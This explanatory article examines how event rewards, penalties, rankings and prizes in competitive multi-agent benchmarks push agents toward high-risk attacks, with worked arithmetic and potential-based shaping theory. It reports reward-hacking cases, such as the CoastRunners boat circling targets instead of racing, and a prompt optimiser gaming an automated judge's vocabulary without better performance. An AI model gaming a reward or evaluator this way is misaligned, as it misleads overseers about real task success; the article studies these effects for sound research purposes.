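# Reward design in competitive multi-agent benchmarks and the incentive to attack at high risk

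## What competitive benchmarks reward, and how a good score can go with a lost match

A competitive benchmark tests artificial agents by having them play against one another under fixed rules, in games such as shooting matches, races and strategy games, so that researchers can compare the results. A win comes only at the end of a game, so it gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Designers therefore often award points for smaller achievements along the way, such as a kill, a hit or an overtake. These rewards can teach an agent to attack more often, and at worse odds, than is best for winning.

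An early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. They then trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and did not finish the race. Its score was still on average 20% above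 that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

The agent had correctly learned that circling earned more points than finishing, because the targets came back and crossing the finish line earned none. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as rewards meant to guide the agent towards finishing, and notes that such guidance can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the added reward equals the change in a score attached to each state of the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case from a 2018 experiment on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must climb a ladder to fetch a key. The trained agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder, which gave a reward every time, because completing the level ended the game and any further reward.

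The CoastRunners example is ten years old, but milder versions of the fault still appear during development. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) present a team shooting-and-spellcasting game in which one character, the Priest, heals the others. When they rewarded the Priest for all healing, most of it went to allies who were already at full health, so they changed the reward to count only healing that restored missing health.

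### The terms, in one shooting game

In a hypothetical game, two agents each start with 100 points of health and a rocket launcher. Each rocket that hits takes off 10 points. Health packs lie around the arena. An agent whose health runs out loses immediately, and if both are alive after ten minutes, the one with more health wins.

| Term | Meaning | In the shooting game |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the contest exists to decide | Winning the match |
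| Event reward | Points for a particular thing happening | +1 for each rocket that hits |
| Action reward or action cost | Points paid or charged for choosing an action, whatever comes of it | −0.1 for each rocket fired, hit or miss |
| Win-only reward (papers also say "sparse" or "terminal") | A reward that arrives only at the end | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Shaped reward (papers also say "dense") | A win-only reward with event or action terms added to guide learning | +1 or −1 at the end, plus 0.05 for each hit |
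| Local metric | A measure of part of the play | Damage dealt per match |

Suppose agent A stands in the open and trades rockets, while agent B keeps breaking off to collect health packs. A lands fourteen hits and B lands ten. B takes 140 points of damage but picks up 50 points of health, so it survives with 10, while A dies and loses the match. A still leads by 14 to 10 on the event reward and by 140 to 100 on damage dealt.

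Whether a shaped reward repeats this mistake depends on the size of the reward per hit. At 0.05 per hit, A's loss with fourteen hits is worth −0.3, while a cautious win on health with only five hits would have been worth 1.25. At 0.25 per hit, the loss would be worth 2.5, more than the 2.25 for the win.

Real reward lists mix these ingredients. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the shooting game Doom. They rewarded kills and picking up items, and penalised suicides and losing health, all of which are event rewards. They also penalised shooting, which is an action cost. In their early attempts, the agents fired at will on the chance that an enemy would walk into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition did not stop this, and a large one stopped them firing at all. Lample and Chaplot attributed the problem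 to the agents' inability to detect enemies reliably. Adjusting the penalty could not fix that, but performance improved dramatically once training included predicting whether an enemy was on the screen.

A single number can also set how much damage an agent will accept in order to do damage. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, a benchmark built on fighting games such as Street Fighter, use the shaped reward

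r = α [ λ × (damage dealt) − (damage taken) + bonus ],

where α only scales the total and the bonus is positive for a win and negative for a loss. They describe λ as the control on aggressiveness, and by default they set it to 3 in three of their five games and to 1 in the other two. At λ = 3 an exchange that costs the agent two points of health for every one it takes off the opponent still earns 3 − 2 = 1 on the spot, though between fighters who start level, whoever keeps making that exchange runs out of health first. The bonus pulls the other way, and Li and colleagues chose the whole formula so that the policy that wins more should also earn more on average. Still, the arithmetic of the contest has changed. Add up both fighters' rewards, leaving the bonuses aside, and the sum is α(λ − 1) times the total damage. At λ = 1 that is zero, as it should be in a contest where one side's gain is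 the other's loss. At λ = 3 both fighters profit from a bloodier match.

Local metrics can mislead even when they look like the objective. In the game of Hawili and colleagues, two teams of five play to 20 points, and a kill is worth one point, or two if the victim dies in the strip beside its own starting end. Across the nine systems in the first tournament, the rate of kills had almost no rank correlation with strength as measured by wins and losses (+0.02), while the rate of deaths fell as strength rose (−0.83). The evidence is thin, because there were only nine systems and Hawili and colleagues tested 138 measures at once. They call these two trends exploratory because neither remains significant after correction for so many tests. But the result fits the rules of the game, since a team that kills quickly but dies just as quickly gains no advantage.

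### Training, ranking and the prompt

The same points can have quite different effects depending on whether designers use them as the reward that trains an agent, as the score that ranks it in a benchmark, or as part of the instructions that a language model reads before it plays.

Hawili and colleagues officially score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and the league table uses only wins, losses and draws. To train their own baseline agents, they add terms that include 0.05 for a share in a kill and −0.05 for every death on the team. An agent that shares in twenty kills gets 1.00 from the kill term, as much as for a win. Deaths offset this reward, so an agent that shares in 18 kills while its team suffers 20 deaths gets a net −0.10 from the two terms, before the −1 for losing. Damage dealt adds 0.001 per health point, and no term penalizes damage taken. Researchers who submit agents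 to the tournament can train them with these terms, write others or use none.

The Doom competitions of 2016 and 2017 ranked entrants by "frags", meaning kills minus suicides, as Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) report in *ViZDoom Competitions*. The sum of event rewards was therefore the objective. Being killed by an opponent did not lower a bot's score, and in 2016 a dead bot came back at once. The bot F1 won one of that year's two tracks with 559 frags and 413 deaths. Arnold, the entry of Lample and Chaplot, came second with 413 frags and 217 deaths. It also came second in the other track, where it died five times and the winner died 83 times. Arnold had been penalised for lost health in training, but Wydmuch and colleagues attribute its fewer deaths to its hard-coded crouching, since none of the bots could aim vertically.

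If those bots were ranked by frags per death in the same matches, Arnold would win both tracks. For 2017 the organisers kept the scoring but added a ten-second wait after each death to encourage survival over "reckless killing". The bot that won the first track that year also died least. The 2017 competition also had new entrants, new maps and a ban on crouching, so nobody can say how much the wait contributed.

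With language models, a designer can set the incentive more directly by writing the scoring scheme into the prompt, for instance that each kill earns a point and the highest total wins. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) gives a formula that could describe the effect. It models each agent in a debate under competitive pressure as maximising λ₁ × (success at the task) + λ₂ × (success against the others), where λ₁ and λ₂ are both between 0 and 1. The formula describes behaviour, and a larger λ₂ represents an agent that gives more priority to beating its rivals. It takes experiments to find out how far a prompt moves a model in that direction.

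A benchmark's score changes an agent's behaviour only if someone trains the agent on it, tells the agent about it, or selects agents by it. Otherwise the score merely describes play that would have happened anyway. Hawili and colleagues ran a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 90 games. Its prompt held the public rules, what each character could see and the legal moves, so the payment of 0.05 per kill could not have touched it. It won none of the 90 games and used its basic ability 31 times a game, against 271 for its opponents. A reader who knew only the training rewards of the other agents would have guessed wrong about this one. (The model played with its reasoning mode off and no memory of earlier turns, so the result says little about larger models.)

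Selection is the easiest of these routes to overlook because it doesn't require any agent to learn. If a league table awards points for kills and the organisers keep the top half, the next season will be full of reckless agents. Developers also select agents. The Doom teams knew that frags would decide the contest when they chose which bot to send. Hawili and colleagues pick the final version of each baseline by its average point margin, a local metric. They also report kills and deaths because a team that avoids fights can have a misleadingly good margin.

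Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly divides the ways a score can act on language-model systems in general into changes to the weights, selection among outputs, and repeated revision of a stored prompt. The last differs a little from stating an incentive, because an optimiser rewrites the prompt until the score goes up. In one production case that Wahi cites, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change. The paper presents a framework and reports no new experiments on models, but it gives a usable warning sign: the score rises from one version to the next while an independent measure of the task falls. In the shooting game, that would mean more hits per match but fewer matches won.

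### When boldness counts as an error

High-risk aggression here means attacking when the chance of success is below the break-even probability, the level above which attacking helps with the objective. This level depends on the state of the match. In the shooting game with thirty seconds left, the agent that is behind on health will lose if it does nothing. A charge that works one time in five raises its chance of winning from zero to 20%, so charging is good play even though it usually fails. The agent that is ahead will almost certainly win by staying behind cover. If it charges with a 70% chance of success and dies otherwise, it loses nearly a third of the matches it would have won. That charge is high-risk aggression, even though it is far more likely to succeed than the other agent's.

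Hawili and colleagues built eight endgame puzzles on this principle, each a nearly lost position with a verified way to win. In one, the team trails 17 to 19 with five moves left. The solution uses a teammate as bait for an enemy's charge, while a Priest with one point of health uses every heal to keep the bait alive. That would be a poor gamble early in a match, but at 17 to 19 it wins. None of the nine tournament systems solved any of the puzzles. Together they won 23 of 18,432 attempts, about the same rate as random play.

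A win-only reward can also produce the opposite error, passivity, in which agents decline attacks that the objective would favour. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, rewards changes in the health gap between the teams and adds +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. According to its documentation, the −1 often makes agents avoid combat altogether. *TABX* therefore counts a timeout with equal health as a loss for the agents being trained, so they cannot avoid the penalty by hiding.

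### Self-play, Elo and exploitability

Most agents in this field learn at least partly by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so the opponent improves along with the learner. Designers usually mix in other opponents, because an agent that plays only itself learns to beat its own habits. Hawili and colleagues use the current version of the agent as the opponent in 60% of training games, one of its twelve newest saved copies in 20%, a model from a fixed set of older ones in 15%, and a hand-written program in 5%.

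To compare the finished agents, benchmarks borrow the Elo rating from chess. It uses only results, so a win with two kills counts the same as a win with twenty. If A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above their opponent has about a 76% chance of winning, ignoring draws. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more when the result is more surprising.

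An Elo rating measures an agent's strength only against the pool of opponents that produced it. An agent can do well against that pool and still be exploitable, meaning that an opponent who has learned its habits can beat it. Li and colleagues measure exploitability by freezing an agent and training a fresh opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. Their highest-rated agent scored 1682, compared with 1395 for the game's built-in fighter on the same side of the screen, but opponents trained to beat it won about 94% of the time. Agents trained with their other methods lost between 88% and 100% of the time in the same test. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and throwing low kicks at the right moment. A reckless style can therefore earn a high rating as long as no opponent in the pool has learned to exploit it.

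## When a risky attack pays: the arithmetic of event points and the theorem on safe shaping

Suppose an agent is in a shooting match with several players still alive. If it holds its position, it wins half the time. It could instead attack a nearby opponent. If the attack succeeds, which happens with probability q, the agent's chance of winning rises to 0.8. If the attack fails, the agent is eliminated and cannot win.

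If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, holding is worth 0.5 and attacking is worth 0.8q. Attacking therefore helps only if q is above 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, the break-even probability for the objective. An attack that works six times in ten would lower the agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.48.

If each kill also earns a bonus worth half a win, a successful attack brings 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 on average. Holding still brings 0.5, so the break-even probability falls to 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385. When q is 0.45, the agent would win more often by holding, but it attacks because attacking now earns an average of 1.3 × 0.45 = 0.585. Its expected score rises by 17%, while its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.36, a 28% drop.

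"Half a win" here means half the gap between the rewards for winning and losing. If a win gives +1 and a loss −1, the gap is 2 and the same bonus would be a full point. Much smaller bonuses do much less harm to a single decision. Hawili and colleagues give 0.05 for a share in a kill, which is one fortieth of their gap. On its own, that bonus would lower the break-even probability in this example only from 0.625 to 0.606.

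The example rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent makes no further kills after this decision. If holding also led to kills later, the bonus would raise the value of holding too. With an average of 0.625 later kills, holding would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125, and the break-even probability would return to 0.8125 / 1.3 = 0.625. More generally, a kill bonus leaves the break-even probability unchanged only if the ratio of expected kills to expected wins is the same for holding as for a successful attack. This is always true in a duel that ends with the first kill, because every kill is a win. It fails where an agent can win by surviving, or can kill often and still lose.

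The second assumption is that nobody eliminates the agent after it holds or after its attack succeeds, so from then on it can lose only on points when time runs out. This assumption doesn't affect the bonus, but it matters a good deal once the designer tries to correct the bonus with a penalty.

### A penalty that fits one situation

Suppose the designer keeps the kill bonus and charges the agent an amount c for elimination. Attacking is now worth 1.3q − c(1 − q), and it beats holding when q is above

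(0.5 + c) / (1.3 + c).

To bring this back to 0.625, c has to be about 0.83. The agent then attacks exactly when the objective favours attacking.

But the designer chose that penalty for an agent that wins half the time by holding. Suppose a trailing agent wins only 0.2 of the time by holding, and a successful attack would still raise its chance of winning to 0.8. It should attack whenever q is above 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With the bonus and the penalty together, it attacks only when q is above (0.2 + 0.83) / (1.3 + 0.83), or about 0.48. At q = 0.4 it therefore holds and wins 20% of its matches, when attacking would have won 32%. An agent that is ahead attacks too readily. If it wins 0.7 of the time by holding, it should attack only when q is above 0.875, but with these rewards it attacks when q is above 0.72.

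| Situation | Chance of winning by holding | Break-even for the objective | With the kill bonus | With the bonus and the 0.83 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Level | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.385 | 0.625 |
| Trailing | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The same reward scheme makes the leading agent attack too readily and the trailing agent too reluctantly, and no single penalty can correct both. If h is the chance of winning by holding, w the chance after a successful attack and b the bonus, the penalty that restores the right break-even probability is hb / (w − h). This is 0.17 for the trailing agent, 0.83 for the level one and 3.5 for the leader. To set the right penalty every time, a designer would have to know the state of the match and estimate the chance of winning.

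The penalty works less well without the second assumption. If every loss is an elimination, as in a match that runs until one player is left, the agent risks the penalty when it holds as well as when it attacks. In the level position, a penalty of 0.83 then raises the break-even probability only from 0.385 to about 0.47. No penalty of any size raises it to 0.625, because a larger punishment for losing makes the kill bonus relatively smaller but never removes it.

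### Added rewards that cancel over a match

There is a way to add rewards during play without disturbing any of these decisions. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved it in 1999 for a single agent acting in a fixed environment. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, which is meant to express how promising the state is. When play moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

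F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) restates the result that, whatever Φ the designer chooses, the best policy for the original task remains the best with the added rewards. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the ranking of all policies also stays the same.

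To prove this, we add up the shaping rewards over a match with states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, setting γ to 1 for simplicity. These rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the last state always has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on how the agent plays. Adding the same number to the total reward of every possible match cannot make one way of playing better than another. With γ below 1, the same cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

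*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must be zero in the last state of every training game, including games that the programmer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The paper gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If the good ending has a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1000, a learner with any discount factor above 10/99 will prefer the worthless ending.

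This also explains why an ordinary kill bonus is not of the safe form. Suppose a designer tries to write the bonus as a potential, with Φ equal to 0.5 times the number of kills so far. Each kill then immediately earns 0.5, as it does under the bonus. But the potential has to return to zero at the end of the match, so the final step deducts 0.5 for every kill. An ordinary kill bonus omits this deduction, and in the example above that omission lowers the break-even probability from 0.625 to 0.385.

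In games where opponents come back to life, a second difficulty is that an agent can kill the same opponent repeatedly, ending up each time in practically the same position with another bonus. A potential that depends only on the position has the same value at the start and end of such a loop, so without discounting, the rewards it adds around the loop sum to zero. With rewards of this kind, the boat in CoastRunners could not have profited from circling. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in a hypothetical football robot. If it is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring goals, it may touch the ball over and over and never try to score. The slides also give an example of excessive caution, in which a cycling agent earns points for keeping its balance. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the agent may do best by riding in circles.

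### Using the chance of winning as the potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested a particular choice of Φ, the value of each state under the best play. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, that value is the chance of winning. Return to the level agent with γ at 1, and let its potential be 0.5 before it decides. Holding leaves the potential at 0.5 and earns nothing for now. A successful attack earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a failed one earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The average for attacking is

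0.3q − 0.5(1 − q) = 0.8q − 0.5,

which is positive exactly when q is above 0.625. For the trailing agent, success earns 0.6 and failure −0.2, so the average is 0.8q − 0.2 and the agent breaks even at 0.25. Both values from the objective survive. The penalty for a failed attack is now large for an agent with a lot to lose and small for one with little to lose, which a fixed penalty could not manage.

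Over the whole match, too, a win is always worth exactly 1 more than a loss, with or without a kill. If the level agent attacks successfully and goes on to win, it gets 0.3 for the attack, 1 for the win and −0.8 when the potential drops to zero, a total of 0.5. If it kills its opponent and then loses, it gets 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, the same as for a failed attack. Holding also gives 0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss.

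Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) show in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that with this potential an agent can find the right action from the immediate reward alone. They also explain that nobody can have this potential in practice, because a designer who could compute the true chance of winning in every state would already know how to play the game. Designers therefore have to look for a good approximation.

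A bad approximation doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the rewards the agent receives first. Suppose the designer overrates the position after a kill and gives it a potential of 0.95. The immediate reward then favors attacking once q reaches 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The shaping deducts the 0.95 at the end, so an agent that takes the whole match into account still waits until q reaches 0.625. An agent that has not yet learned to connect the attack with the later deduction will attack too early.

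*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada et al., 2020) applied a closely related idea to Japanese mahjong. On the Tenhou platform, where the system played, a game consists of about 8 to 12 rounds, and the final reward depends on how the four players rank by total score. A single round's score is a poor guide to how well someone played it, because a player with a big lead may rightly let the third- or fourth-placed player win a late round to keep first place. The Suphx team therefore trained a network on the records of top human players to predict a game's final reward from the rounds played so far. They rewarded each round by the change in that prediction, so a leader who gives away a harmless round loses little or no reward.

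The theorem does not strictly cover this design, because the rewards for the rounds replace the final reward instead of supplementing it. They add up to the last prediction minus the first, so if the predictions are wrong, the objective changes. The finished system ranked above 99.99% of the officially ranked human players on Tenhou, but it combined several new techniques, so its rank does not show how much this one contributed.

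### When several agents learn at once

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies to one agent in an environment that doesn't change. In a competitive game, the environment includes other players, who are usually learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that opponents can be treated as part of the environment while their policies are fixed, but not while all players are changing. When they all change at once, there is no single best policy for the added rewards to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

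Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other players' policies are held fixed, then by the same cancellation, the added rewards shift the remaining player's total by the potential of the starting state, whatever policy it picks, so its best reply stays the same. When this is true of every player, the original and new games have the same equilibria. The result holds however many players receive the added rewards. Lu and colleagues reached the same result independently and allowed each player its own potential.

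Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added rewards do not have the potential-based form, there are two routes to the same state on which they add up to different totals. They constructed a game in which the route with the smaller total carries an ordinary reward worth half the difference. A player should take that route without the added rewards, but the other route with them. This proves that such rewards do damage in some game, but not that they do so in every game. For example, a kill bonus is harmless in the duel above, where every kill is a win.

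Added rewards that preserve a game's equilibria can still influence which one the agents find if there are several. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents then pick one of two actions without knowing the other's choice. If the choices match, they earn 10 points, and if not, they lose 10. The safe route and the two ways of matching are the game's three equilibria. The risky route is worth taking only if the first agent expects a match at least 95% of the time, since the expected score, 10p − 10(1 − p), equals 9 at p = 0.95.

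Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents for 100,000 rounds and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without added rewards, the agents ended up playing the best equilibrium 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to a match, they ended up playing it 100% of the time, and after 2,000 rounds they were already more likely to play it than the agents without added rewards ever became. With a potential that rose along the path to a mismatch, the agents learned to take the safe route and stopped playing the best equilibrium altogether. They did not learn to mismatch, because that isn't an equilibrium.

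A fourth group received bonuses that were not potential-based: 5 points for entering the starting state, 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. Excluding the first bonus, which agents received on every route, a mismatch was now worth −10 + 10 + 30 = 30 points, a match 20 and the safe route 9. These agents learned to mismatch, the worst outcome of the original game. Grześ shows that a potential can do the same harm if it breaks the rule about endings. If the game stops after the second move and the mismatch state keeps a large enough potential, a mismatch becomes an equilibrium.

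The result with the misleading potential matters most for high-risk aggression, because the added rewards satisfied the theorem and still made the agents too cautious and worse off. In a game with one equilibrium in which everybody rushes and another in which everybody waits, a potential that favoured early fights could presumably push learning towards rushing. Garrido-Merchán lists a related tendency among the known limits of learning in games. Noisy agents that learn independently tend towards the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure of the others, even if a different one would give everybody a higher payoff. Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss partly avoid this problem because, as Lu and colleagues note, all equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff, so it matters less which one the agents find.

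### What finite training leaves open

The theorem compares finished policies and doesn't cover how long an agent needs to find the best one. This matters because every real agent stops training after a finite number of games. For learners that keep a table of estimated values for each state and action, learning with the added rewards is exactly equivalent to learning without them from a table that starts with the potentials as its estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended this equivalence from one agent to several. A potential therefore acts as a starting estimate, and a bad one may still affect the agent's play when training ends.

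Even with a perfect potential, an agent can learn slowly if its initial estimates of each move's value are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, using the true value of each square as its potential. The best move from any square then earns zero and every other move earns less, which ought to make the task easy. The agent learned quickly when its estimates all started at zero, but when they all started at 1 or all at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried move looks better than the best one, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, any poor move it tries first looks good by comparison, and the agent keeps choosing it.

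Discounting creates another difficulty for an agent in the lead. Let Φ be the agent's chance of winning, here 0.8, and let γ be 0.99. If the agent stays behind cover and its chance remains 0.8, it receives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 at every step. Müller and Kudenko's general condition implies that even an improvement earns a negative reward here if it is smaller than about 0.008 per step. A trailing agent at 0.2 loses only 0.002 per step by waiting. These amounts cancel over the full match, because the deduction at the end is smaller the later the match ends. Early in training, though, the repeated negative rewards might lead the agent that is ahead to leave cover.

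Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, so that the shaping rewards before the final step suit the agent's initial value estimates. The constant also produces one large positive or negative reward on the final step. They expect the method to be less useful when episodes are short or when it matters a lot which ending the agent reaches. The second condition applies to contests that end in a win or a loss.

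The original proofs also assume that the potential of a state never changes, but a designer who estimates the chance of winning from the agent's own games will keep revising that estimate as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) show in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee on policies and equilibria still holds when the potential changes, although the added rewards are no longer equivalent to a set of initial value estimates. Their 2011 proofs further assume that each agent sees the complete state of the game, which players in a shooting match do not. Devlin and Kudenko expect the equilibria to stay the same in this case too if the potential depends on what the agent observes, but they warn that learning may not converge if the potential is unsuitable.

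Most agents in competitive benchmarks use neural networks instead of tables, and the theory offers fewer guarantees for them. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of training several agents to respect given specifications, points out that deep Q-networks, a common type of learner, aren't proven to reach the best policy. An added reward that preserves the best policy doesn't change that. The same study used a discount factor of 1 in its added rewards and 0.95 in most of its learning, although the theorem requires the two to be equal. With such a mismatch, the added rewards don't fully cancel, and the agent keeps a small reward for each step it spends in a promising state. At a 0.8 chance of winning, it would gain 0.04 for each step it prolongs the match. *SAT-MARL* found the practical effect negligible in its own case.

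Only experiments can show whether the safe, potential-based form also speeds up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary added rewards in training a humanoid robot to walk. The ordinary rewards depend on how good the agent's current state is at each step, while the potential-based ones depend on how much the state has improved. The potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended less on the size of the rewards.

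## How rankings and prizes reward gambling and harm to rivals

A contest that gives no points for kills or hits can still make a bad gamble attractive if it has many entrants and rewards only the winner. Suppose ten entrants each submit an agent, and the highest-scoring agent takes the only prize, with ties broken by lot. Each entrant chooses between a safe strategy that always scores 60 and a gamble that scores 100 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. The gamble's mean score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, less than half the safe strategy's score.

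If all ten play safe, each has a 0.1 chance of the prize. An entrant who switches to the gamble wins whenever it succeeds, which doubles the entrant's chance of the prize to 0.2 but lowers its mean score from 60 to 28. A failed gamble scores only 10, but a losing score of 59 would also earn nothing.

The prize changes the break-even probability, much as the kill bonus did in the earlier shooting match. The gamble raises the entrant's mean score only if it succeeds with probability above (60 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.556, but if everyone else plays safe, it raises the chance of winning the prize whenever that probability is above 0.1. With n entrants, the threshold for the prize is 1/n, so in a field of 100, a gamble that succeeds 2% of the time still raises the entrant's chance of winning.

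Other entrants can make the same calculation. If some of them gamble, a safe entrant wins only if every gambler fails, and must then draw lots with the other safe entrants. A gambler has to succeed, and then draws lots with any other successful gamblers.

| Gamblers among the other nine | Chance of the prize by playing safe | Chance of the prize by gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.134 |
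| 8 | 0.084 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.134 | 0.100 |

An entrant does better by gambling unless all nine others gamble. In that case, playing safe is better because it wins whenever all nine gambles fail, which happens 0.8⁹ = 13.4% of the time. The equilibrium is therefore nine gamblers and one safe entrant, since nobody can gain by switching alone. The mean score falls from 60 to (9 × 28 + 60) / 10 = 31.2, and the entrants as a group gain nothing because there is still only one prize.

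However, the winning score, which was always 60 when everyone played safe, now averages about 95. Anyone who judged the agents only by the winner's score would conclude that they had improved.

Gambling is correct play if the contest exists to decide who comes first on the day, as a single race does, but if it exists to find the agent that plays best on average, the prize rewards the wrong thing. Organisers can reduce the problem by ranking entrants on their average over many rounds. Over ten rounds, a gambler needs at least six successes to average more than 60, which happens only 0.6% of the time. Three rounds are not enough, because the gambler then averages more than 60 in 10.4% of cases, still slightly more than the safe entrant's 10%. Even in a long series, an entrant who is behind going into the last round has reason to gamble.

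### Tournaments among workers and forecasters

Economists have studied the same effect in firms that promote or pay people by rank. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) uses a standard tournament model but lets workers choose how much their output varies as well as its average. The model has one equilibrium, in which workers take too much risk and put in little effort. High risk discourages effort because workers gain from effort only if it changes the ranking, and the more output varies, the more luck decides the ranking.

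Hvide also shows that giving the highest prize to the "most moderate" output can keep risk low and effort high. In the example with ten entrants, a lone gambler would never win such a prize, because scores of 100 and 10 are both further from the rest of the field than 60 is. But an agent much better than the others would not win it either, which is a problem for a benchmark.

Signs of this behaviour also appear outside the models. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) cite research on mutual funds that take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers, and on sports clubs that almost go bankrupt trying to win.

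Forecasting contests show the effect most precisely, because a forecaster's only decision is which probability to report. Organisers usually score these reports with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. A common choice is 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If organisers paid every forecaster according to this score, forecasters would maximise their expected pay by reporting honestly. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who also care about beating someone else. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to zero or one than the one they believe.

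*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. One believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival believes 0.9. If both report honestly, she scores higher only when the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time. Reporting 0.95 lowers her expected score under the rule above only slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.82.

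This happens in real contests. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on predicting the results of an American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who said he modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes.

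Changing how the ranking is computed cannot fully solve this problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner, with no element of chance, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best choice. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report do not affect who wins.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose to award the prize by a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far their score exceeds the average of the others' scores. With two forecasters, the lottery can give each a chance of one half plus half the difference between their scores. In the example, the first forecaster then expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 0.95, so she has no reason to exaggerate. With only one event, though, the lottery hardly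 separates good forecasters from bad ones. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other method that keeps people honest picks the more accurate of two forecasters more often from one event. With many events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches certainty, provided that learning about one event would not change anyone's forecast of another.

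Exaggerated forecasts are sometimes better for the organiser than honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they are honest. But Witkowski and colleagues argue that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

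### Why a ranking rewards harm to rivals

The lottery works for forecasters because, unlike players in many games, they cannot lower one another's scores. An agent whose reward is its own score minus the average of the others' would gain by lowering their scores, and an agent rewarded by rank could too.

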